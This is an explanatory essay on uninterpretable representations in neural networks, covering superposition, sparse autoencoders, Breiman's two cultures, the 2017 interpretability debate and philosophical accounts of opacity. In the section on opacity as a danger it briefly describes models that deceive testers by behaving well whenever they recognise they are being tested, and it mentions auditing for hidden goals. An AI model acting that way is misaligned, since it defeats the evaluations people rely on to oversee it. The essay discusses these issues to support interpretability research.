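# Uninterpretable representations in neural networks: a problem to solve or a sign of new insight?

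## What it means for a learned representation to be uninterpretable

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. These layers produce thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, and the patterns in those numbers are the network's internal representations. Anyone with access to the network can print the numbers, but often nobody can say which property of the input a given pattern stands for or how later layers use it. Some machine-learning researchers consider this a defect because it could hide faults. Others suspect that some of these patterns record real structure in the world for which people have no concept yet. Both views depend on what the representations contain and why people fail to interpret them.

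### How training produces representations

A network's layers consist of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that input. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network for recognising cats, which receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers and returns a probability for each label. The layers between the pixels and the probabilities are called hidden layers.

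The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. The outputs improve over very many repetitions. People choose the data, the number of layers and how the loss is calculated, but not what the hidden neurons will respond to, and these neurons can come to respond to any pattern that lowers the loss. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

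Freeborn demonstrates on a small scale how foreign a learned representation can be. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons each to reproduce a smooth landscape with a central peak and a crater. The formula for the landscape consists of cosines and exponentials, but the trained network instead approximates the surface with flat facets joined edge to edge, because ReLU neurons can only make flat pieces.

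The philosopher Eamon Duede points out that the mathematical details of a network are fully open to inspection. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation": a functional sense, meaning a pattern of activity with an identifiable effect on behaviour, and a relational sense, meaning something that corresponds to a thing in the world. A representation is opaque, or uninterpretable, when no person can at present state what it stands for or what it does in the network. Opacity therefore depends on the reader as much as on the network, and it can end without any change to the weights.

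### Features, concepts and probes

Suppose a hidden layer has only three neurons, and a photograph of a zebra gives them the activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. That list is an activation vector. Suppose also that a researcher has found a direction that goes with stripes, (0.8, 0, 0.6). To measure how strongly the layer registers stripes, she takes the dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

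0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96

A plain brown horse with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.20 on the same sum. A cut-off at 0.5 separates the two animals.

A probe is a simple classifier, trained on a network's activations, that tests whether a given concept can be read from them. To probe for stripes, a researcher collects photographs with and without stripes, records the activations, and fits a direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Probes can read a broad range of properties even from networks with random, untrained weights, according to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A method called TCAV therefore also tests whether the network's classification of an image as "zebra" is sensitive to the vector found for "striped", as AIhub's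 *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) explains.

A probe can only look for something that a person has already thought of. The word "feature" must also cover properties that nobody has thought of, and it has proved hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second covers only properties that people understand, so it would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might find before anyone understands it. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular. Here it is enough to define a feature broadly as a property of the input that the network represents,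 in one neuron or as a direction across many, whether or not it has a name.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another person or model and used to help with a task. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. Much of the disagreement about opacity is over whether unnamed features could become concepts in this sense.

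### Superposition, and a tool for undoing it

Interpreting a network would be easy if every feature had its own neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mostly to one feature, such as curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping sets of neurons for different features.

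Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. Two neurons have to store three features: red, green and blue. Two perpendicular directions would leave no room for a third, so the three directions point away from one another at 120 degrees:

red = (1, 0)
green = (−0.5, 0.87)
blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between any two of them, measured by their dot product, is −0.5. If the input is pure red at strength 1, the two neurons, which output plain sums in this example, give (1, 0). The next layer reads off each colour by a dot product and gets 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The negative values are interference, traces of red in the readings for the other colours. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). Green alone and blue alone also give correct readings.

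Mixtures are read out less accurately. Red and green together at full strength read out as 0.5, 0.5, 0, which is the right colours at half their strength. Red at 1 with green at 0.4 reads out as 0.8, 0, 0, so the green is lost. All three colours at equal strength cancel to (0, 0), the same output the neurons give when there is no colour. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

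The scheme therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input. Shi and colleagues compare the errors for two features and one neuron, where each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A neuron that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of p. A neuron that stores one as +1 and the other as −1 is wrong only when both are present, and then it is wrong about both, so its expected error is 2p². If each feature appears in one input out of twenty, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Small trained networks show the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

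The neurons are then no longer the natural units for a person trying to interpret the network. In the colour example, the first neuron reacts to all three colours and the second goes up for green and down for blue, so neither has a sensible name, although the three directions do. Linear probes can also perform poorly. When two features share one neuron, no linear probe explains more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with ReLU comes close to perfect as they become rarer. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. Researchers dispute whether large networks store features this way, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

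If it is true, one would like to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for this purpose: it rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In its simplest form, as Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, sets it out, the activation vector h goes in, a much longer list of feature strengths f comes out, and a second step rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

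f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂f + b₂
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The columns of W₂ are the learned directions, each usually held at length 1. The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. If training minimized only this error, the autoencoder could copy the neurons and explain nothing. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. It would push all of them to zero without the reconstruction error, which is needed for the features to account for what is in the model. The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder loses in exchange for a shorter description.

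The colours show how the penalty picks out the right directions. A list made of the neurons' own axes, left, right, up and down, can rebuild green perfectly as 0.5 of "left" plus 0.87 of "up", at a penalty of 1.37λ. A list that contains the green direction needs a single entry of strength 1, at a penalty of λ, so its loss is lower. The penalty also pushes the strengths below their true values, because it depends on how strong a feature is as well as whether it is present. Neither term in the loss measures whether people can understand the features. Users of the method assume that short descriptions will tend to be readable, and someone still has to look at the inputs that activate each entry and decide what they have in common.

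Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained network by studying its parts.

### Four reasons for opacity

Researchers may fail to read a representation because it holds a familiar concept in an awkward code. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, though, so rotating them back restores the original without loss. Superposition produces a more awkward code, and so can the network's method of calculation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the strategy only in retrospect, though the mathematics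 was old. Once someone finds the code, researchers can interpret this kind of representation using concepts people already had.

A representation may instead capture a real pattern that has no human name. Freeborn takes a test for "real" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern in some data is real if it has a finite description that is more compact than a list of the data and supports predictions materially better than chance. The test does not depend on human vocabulary, so a pattern learned by a network could pass it even if no person has noticed that pattern. Sharkey and colleagues think that an AI system that outperforms every human-designed tool in some science probably represents something about the world that people do not know. That inference is open to doubt, since Schut and colleagues list computing power and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge as other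 possible sources of superhuman performance.

Another possibility is that the representation is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Image models have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Fingers are easy to name, so such a representation stays opaque mainly because nobody thought to look for them in a fish detector. Shortcuts are a problem for Dennett's test because, within the training photographs, fingers do compress the data and predict the right answer. Researchers would have to test the model on photographs of fish that nobody is holding to tell whether it had learned a shortcut or made a discovery, because they can't tell from the activation pattern alone.

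There may also be no concept to name, because the representation is a collection of special cases with no unifying rule. In that case, better tools will not help researchers find one. Freeborn suspects that this is common. On his "fractured understanding" hypothesis, deep networks often track real regularities, but in locally reliable fragments that do little to support one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes something similar, but adds that the fragments become entangled, so that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other, even in a network that scores well on benchmarks.

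People who expect opacity to come from shortcuts and patchwork will see it as a problem, while those who expect it to come from unnamed patterns will see it as a source of insight. A single network may be opaque for several reasons. One layer of an imaginary fish classifier could hold "fin" in a rotated code, a regularity in the scales that no biologist has described, a shortcut based on the fishermen's fingers, and a heap of exceptions for odd photographs. The reasons may also differ between networks. According to Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks that weaker networks are hard to read because their concepts are confused, and expects networks beyond human level to be hard to read because their concepts are clear but alien.

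### Two overlapping sets and two attitudes

Many discussions of the subject now borrow a picture from Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind. She draws two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what machines represent. She is most interested in M − H, the things that only machines represent. Her standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled commentators and changed the course of the game. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she compared the gap between the circles to the gap between languages. The Korean word *jeong* names an affection somewhere between liking and love that only grows with time, and an outsider needs to know a good deal about Korean culture to grasp it. She argued that people and machines have even less in common to start from.

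The circles overlap less neatly than the drawing suggests. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection, so a neuron that tracks "sentiment" probably tracks something slightly different from what people mean by the word. A familiar concept in an awkward code still belongs in the overlap, while M − H contains unnamed patterns and may also contain unnoticed shortcuts and patchworks. Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, which makes everything in M − H sound worth learning. It is safer to reserve the term "machine-unique knowledge" for what a model represents and uses but people do not yet know. Kim places both move 37 and unexpected machine behaviour in M − H, so the drawing alone gives no reason to favour treating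 uninterpretable representations as a problem or as a sign of new insight.

To those who see a problem, an opaque representation is a part of the network that nobody has checked. A network that relies on fingers and one that relies on fins can get the same score on the same photographs, and the difference may show only once one of them is in use. The purpose of interpreting a network is to catch such differences before then. According to Hubinger, Olah puts auditing first, which means examining what a system has learned before releasing it and, if it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, discarding it and training another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance". On this view, success means leaving less of the network uninterpreted, and any new scientific concept found along the way would be a bonus.

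Those who see uninterpretable representations as a sign of insight think that what a network has learned may be worth more than what it outputs. Olah's circle uses the term "microscope AI" for training a model to predict some body of data, studying what it has learned, and letting people act on what they find. He expects the abstractions of very strong systems to be extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, though in a comment under Hubinger's post he added that they would take more and more effort to understand. Kim wants a language that would let people "learn from and be inspired by AI", as the abstract of her 2022 keynote puts it, and Schut and colleagues have tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas taken from the program AlphaZero. People who hold this view worry that labelling every feature with the nearest existing word would lose whatever was new in it, so Hewitt and colleagues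 propose coining new words for machine concepts.

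## What machine-learning researchers have said about opacity

In 2001, before today's neural networks, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that an uninterpretable model may hold better knowledge than an interpretable one. The journal published his paper with replies from critics, and much of the later debate already appears in that exchange.

### Breiman and his critics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns input variables into a result. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assume a formula for what happens inside the box, often a weighted sum plus random noise, then fit the weights to data and interpret them as facts about nature. The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure, such as a neural network, that predicts well on new cases. Breiman had spent thirteen years as a freelance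 consultant, working on problems such as forecasting smog in Los Angeles, and had come to judge models by their predictions.

Leo Breiman objected that a formula's readable weights describe the formula, and describe nature only if the formula matches it. The usual checks for a match were weak. He built an artificial problem with seven dimensions and controlled how far the true relationship departed from a linear one. Standard tests did not reject the linear formula until the departure was extreme.

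Breiman granted that readable models usually predict worse. He gave a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which grows a hundred or so trees with some randomness in each and predicts by majority vote, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His friends in biostatistics told him that doctors would choose the readable model. He thought they had misunderstood the goal, which he said was "not interpretability, but accurate information."

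Breiman's main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that every patient will survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, had an error rate of 17.4%, and its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the important ones. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%. Breiman tested how much each variable mattered to the forest's predictions by shuffling its values among the patients and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most, and a forest that used only one of them still had an error rate of 14.3%. The two were highly correlated, so either could replace the other, which would explain why an earlier analysis had not settled on them. In another data set, on liver disease, the forest's measure of similarity between patients divided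 the severe cases into two groups, one with high scores on three blood tests and one with low scores.

Breiman got all these results without examining the individual trees. But shuffling can only rank variables that people have already measured and named, so it cannot reveal a concept they lack. The two groups of liver patients come closer to a discovery, though he reported no medical follow-up.

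Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 different solutions with about the same test error. Each gave a different picture of how the inputs led to the output. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one incident. At least some of what such a network contains must therefore be an accident of its starting weights, which should worry anyone who hopes to learn about nature by looking inside it.

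David Cox, one of the statisticians who replied, accepted "somewhat against the grain" that black-box prediction is sometimes the better choice, and suggested flood warnings and short-term economic forecasts as examples. In such cases the new data resemble the old. Often, however, statisticians have to predict what will happen under conditions that their data do not cover, such as how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, or how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

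Bradley Efron, of Stanford University, complained that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He also questioned the hepatitis result. When he repeatedly analysed resampled data, variable 12 or 17 came out as important 60% of the time and variable 19 did so 59% of the time, so it was unclear in what sense the pair mattered more. He wrote that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, whereas the doctor behind the hepatitis study also wanted to understand the disease. He held that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes" and build better ones. Twenty years later the statistician Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still held that Breiman had used one component of science, prediction, to mischaracterise the whole.

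### The 2017 debate

By 2017 neural networks had achieved outstanding results in recognising images and speech, and machine-learning researchers were arguing among themselves about the networks' opacity. That December one of their main conferences, Neural Information Processing Systems (then abbreviated to NIPS), held a symposium on interpretability in Long Beach, California. The announcement, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave two reasons for interpreting a network. By working out how a model predicts crime, people could learn what drives crime and design better policies, and anyone who puts a model into a self-driving car needs to understand its rare but serious mistakes.

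The symposium closed with a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both from Microsoft, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University took the other side. The programme entry, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger. Caruana and Simard had also helped to organise the event, according to the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017).

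At a scientific meeting in February 2017, Caruana (2017) observed in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the most accurate learning methods tend to be the least intelligible, and warned that using them in health care can be dangerous. His standard example was a model for pneumonia patients that had learned a misleading lesson about asthma. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he said that people in such fields need to be able to understand, validate, edit and ultimately trust a model. If they can't, they may have to use a less accurate model that they can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues for simple models in all high-stakes decisions.

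LeCun answered that testing is what counts. Drug developers test first on animals and then in trials that doctors stop if too many patients die, and a drug can pass without anyone knowing its mechanism. Doctors recommended aspirin for decades before researchers found out how it worked. Caruana argued that people can find some faults in the testing itself only when they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

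Whether LeCun or Caruana is right about a particular model depends largely on how easily and realistically it can be tested. A Go program can play millions of new games without risk to anyone, so its developers can measure its strength without interpreting its internal workings. A hospital gets its data from patients, and each wrong prediction may harm one. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because drug trials assign treatments at random, which protects the results from many hidden influences, while a model trained on hospital records learns from patients whose treatments were chosen by doctors.

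At the same conference, LeCun defended a broader version of his view against the researcher Ali Rahimi, who had compared machine learning to alchemy because so many of its methods lack a theory. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that technologies have almost always worked before anyone had a theory of them. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone founded thermodynamics. He also wrote that understanding is good and is the purpose of many people in the field, but he objected to treating it as a condition for progress.

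The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, who gave a talk at the symposium, found the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining". Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, suggested defining interpretability as understanding that helps people make sure their systems are safe. She noted that understanding the systems would matter less if they never made mistakes, including faults that accuracy scores do not measure. For example, the developers of an agent meant to be indifferent to being switched off would want to know whether it represents the off-switch and whether that representation affects its decisions. Her definition fits the self-driving car in the symposium's announcement but not the crime model, which could be worth studying for what it had learned even if it never failed.

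### Judging networks by their results

Others in the field doubted that explanations were worth demanding. Peter Norvig of Google thought that people could judge a system's fairness better from its outputs, according to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Scale also made networks difficult to understand. Jason Yosinski, one of the organisers of the 2017 symposium, told Nautilus that understanding a certain network would require some understanding of its 60 million weights. According to the same Nautilus article, requiring a model to be interpretable restricts the solutions it can use, which may reduce its accuracy.

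In a December 2018 interview at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that developers explain how their AI systems work. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, reproduces his answers. Hinton argued that people can't explain most of what they do either. When they hire someone, they rely partly on gut feeling, and demanding an explanation is "forcing them to make up a story". He added that a trained network holds what it has learned in a billion numbers, and that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. He wanted regulators to run experiments instead, to see whether a system is biased or whether it kills fewer people than a human driver would.

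Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, called Hinton's answer "a dangerous position to take". Hinton had begun by saying he was an expert on the technology, not on social policy, and Roff replied that technical choices have social consequences from the design stage on. That is a fair criticism of how he separated technology from policy, but it doesn't weaken his argument about explanations.

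Cox's earlier objection, that tests are informative only about conditions like those of the test, is a more direct difficulty for Hinton. American courts have faced this problem with TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a defendant's DNA is part of a mixed sample. The manufacturer keeps the code secret, and judges have mostly accepted validation studies in its place. The forensic paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried. If a defendant can show that the circumstances fall outside what those studies covered, the manufacturer would have to either let the defence test the program under the new conditions or hand over the code. With a neural network, only the new test would be of much use, because even the people who wrote the code would find it practically uninterpretable.

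A few months after Hinton's interview, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviewed the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He found that in each field, researchers first built in what people knew about the subject. This helped for a while, but general methods that used far more computation later outperformed these systems. He concluded that researchers should build machines that can discover things themselves instead of building their own discoveries into them. Sutton was not writing about interpretability, but if he is right, the strongest systems will have representations that nobody designed. People who want readable representations will then have to work against this trend or interpret the representations after training.

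### Opacity as a danger

Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) shares the premise that developers grow these systems more than they build them, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Hinton's. Amodei wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed when they learn how little developers understand their own systems, because this is almost unprecedented in the history of technology. He was most concerned that training could produce behaviour such as deception without anyone intending it. A model that deceives its testers might behave well in every test, so good results alone cannot rule out deception. Performance tests of the kind LeCun and Hinton recommended depend on the assumption that being tested does not change how the subject behaves. That assumption is reasonable for aspirin or a program that detects pedestrians, but much less so for a system that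 can recognise when it is being tested.

Amodei set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he described the work as a race against the growing power of the models. He runs a company that sells such models and employs a large interpretability team, so he has a stake in people believing that the work is urgent and can succeed. His essay also has a passage that fits the view of uninterpretable representations as a sign of new insight. He noted that models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions and so gain no biological insight from them. He counted that loss among the drawbacks of opacity.

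### Opacity as a source of knowledge

Chris Olah's proposal for microscope AI gives this loss the most weight. People would study a predictive model and take any actions themselves. In a 2020 overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI, Evan Hubinger described the procedure and added a safety check. While the network is still in training, developers use interpretability tools to make sure that it has not begun to pursue goals of its own. They use the same tools to extract what it has learned only after this check.

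Microscope AI is therefore both a safety proposal and a scientific one, and it needs interpretability to show that the network is harmless and to make its knowledge usable. Its obvious weakness is that it must compete with agents, which are faster and cheaper because they act on what they have learned without a person having to learn it first. Companies have mostly built agents. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless include microscope AI in their 2025 list of open problems, alongside monitoring and auditing AI systems for unsafe behaviour. They present mechanistic interpretability as a way both to gain assurance about what AI systems will do and to answer scientific questions, and they do not treat these aims as conflicting.

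Been Kim has moved her own work from explaining models towards teaching people some of the knowledge they contain. The science writer Grace Huckins describes this change in *The Prediction Revolution*, a book on AI and science that MIT Technology Review excerpted on 30 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim borrows an idea from the study of teaching, the "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. She is motivated partly by her young children, whom she wants to be able to become experts in something and to keep their agency and the satisfaction of understanding a subject deeply. These reasons would hold even if people could learn little from the networks. Huckins warns that scientists may learn nothing from the complex networks they use.

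The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, is less willing to treat such understanding as a bonus. He expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". He calls this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Breiman would have judged such a solution by its predictions, and LeCun by its tests, but Krenn thinks even a correct solution would fall short if physicists couldn't understand it. He suggests that new tools, which might themselves use AI, could break the solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

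Krenn and Champion (2026) describe Theseus, an algorithm that designs quantum-optics experiments. It represents each design as a graph and removes every part that the solution does not need, so physicists can usually understand the result immediately. One task was to produce heralded entanglement for qubits, the simplest quantum systems. In heralded entanglement, a separate signal indicates that the particles have become linked. Krenn's group saw at once why the computer's solution worked and extended it to more complicated systems themselves. But the physicists chose graphs because people can read them. The success of Theseus is a good reason to build search programs around readable representations, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could understand and extend representations that a neural network has formed in training.

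### How much researchers expect to understand

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers should aim to explain networks fully from their parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that more than a decade of such attempts had yielded little of practical use. They suspect that the aim itself is at fault, because a large model may be too complex for any explanation that is short enough for a person to grasp and still accurate enough to predict what the model will do. Meteorologists do not track single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise have AI researchers start with large-scale patterns, such as the overall activity that accompanies honest answers, and learn to detect and adjust those. DeepMind and Anthropic have both since turned their interpretability teams towards more immediate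 uses.

Hendrycks and Hiscott agree with Amodei that the dangers are serious but disagree with him about which tools will reduce them. Their approach would lead to fewer discoveries than his, because a researcher who looks for the network activity that goes with honesty already has the concept of honesty. The method is suited to checking a network for known concerns and would seldom find a concept that people lack.

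*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024 by the research organisation AI Impacts, reports a broader survey of the field. In late 2023 the organisation wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. It asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice. It defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision process in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is a good one. Only 20% of those who answered thought this was more likely than not.

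Most of the researchers who replied expected opacity to last at least five years and AI to advance quickly in that time. The response rate was low, so their views may not represent those of the researchers who did not reply. The question concerned explanations that reach ordinary users, which is a stricter standard than whether a specialist can work out part of a network in a laboratory. Respondents were not asked why the reasons would stay hidden, so those who answered "unlikely" could have been thinking of shortcuts, tangled special cases, or sound ideas that nobody has yet learned to express.

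## Arguments from philosophy and statistics

AI Impacts asked researchers whether people would understand AI systems by a certain year. Philosophers have asked whether some computations are impossible for people to understand, however long they study them, and what science would lose if so.

### Opacity that effort cannot remove

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in an article about computer simulations, not neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. His argument about simulations runs as follows:

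1. A process is essentially opaque to people if they cannot know all of its relevant steps.
2. A simulation carries out so many calculations, so fast, that no person or group could examine them all.
3. Simulations are therefore essentially opaque to people.

A large neural network performs billions of multiplications to produce a single answer, so the same reasoning seems to apply to it, which would make its opacity permanent.

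It is hard to decide which steps are relevant. Beisbart (2021) pointed out in *Opacity thought through* that a simulation can be divided into large steps or small ones. A scientist can know every step of a climate simulation if each step is the state of the climate in a given year. If each step is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. To avoid this problem, the philosophers Durán and Formanek have proposed calling a computation opaque when people cannot check by hand that it is correct. Most simulations are opaque in this sense, and so is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which required a machine to examine more than a thousand configurations of a map.

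But a person who cannot check every step may still understand the result. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on a huge amount of tape. The tape would contain information about turbulence and temperature, but physicists understand both without reading it. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which means that a method can become less opaque.

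Kathleen Creel's 2020 distinction between three kinds of transparency helps to specify what would have to change. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs, such as knowing that a fish classifier goes by fins. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code, or in a network the weights, puts those rules into effect, such as knowing which neurons detect fins. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data, such as knowing whether a corrupted file spoiled today's result. Duede judges that trained networks lack both algorithmic and structural transparency, because the rules develop during training. But researchers gained both for the small network that learned modular addition once they recognised that it used Fourier transforms, without having to follow every multiplication.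 Humphreys's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a representation must stay uninterpretable.

### When the network only supplies the idea

Eamon Duede thinks that in much of science, opacity does no harm even while it lasts. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to examine the dream if the experiment works. Duede's argument can be put in three lines:

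1. Scientists must justify a finding, but not the way they came to think of it.
2. When a network only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists then establish by a proof or an experiment, no part of the justification rests on the network.
3. The network's opacity therefore does not weaken the finding.

One of Duede's examples is a 2018 study of earthquakes. The best existing theory of where aftershocks strike scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers divided the ground into blocks and trained a network to predict, from data about the main shock, which blocks would have an aftershock. It scored 0.85, so they knew a much better theory was possible. They then compared the network's map of predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant to aftershocks accounted for nearly all the variation in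 the predictions. No one looked inside the network, and Duede argues that the revised theory is justified independently of it, because the theory fits the physics and predicts better than the old one. In his other example, about mathematical knots, a proof justifies the result.

By the same argument, opacity is a problem when the output is itself the finding, as with a medical diagnosis or a predicted protein structure. The reasons for accepting the output then lie in the network's workings, which nobody can examine. Duede accepts that a record of accurate predictions gives some support, but thinks most disciplines demand more. LeCun and Hinton would disagree, and this is the main point of dispute. Whether an output counts as a finding also depends on how people use it. A predicted protein structure is a finding if a drug company relies on it, but only a hypothesis if a laboratory goes on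 to measure the structure.

A recent example of justification without understanding comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein described computer checks that confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude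 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed, though understanding it would take far longer.

Mathematicians could therefore be certain of the theorem before they understood the proof. The case fits Duede's argument well, because an opaque network found the proof but Lean's checker, which follows known rules, justifies it. However, the proof is an output of the network, not a representation inside it. Someone who mastered all 76,000 lines would understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true but still not know which patterns of activation in Claude had led to the proof.

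Duede's argument has a similar limit for anyone who hopes to learn new concepts from networks. Geophysicists already had names for the three quantities in the earthquake study. They used the network to decide where to look, and they learned something important without finding out what the network represented.

### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) accepts that people often fail to understand a phenomenon after modelling it with a neural network, but she disagrees with critics about the main cause. She mainly blames "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain.

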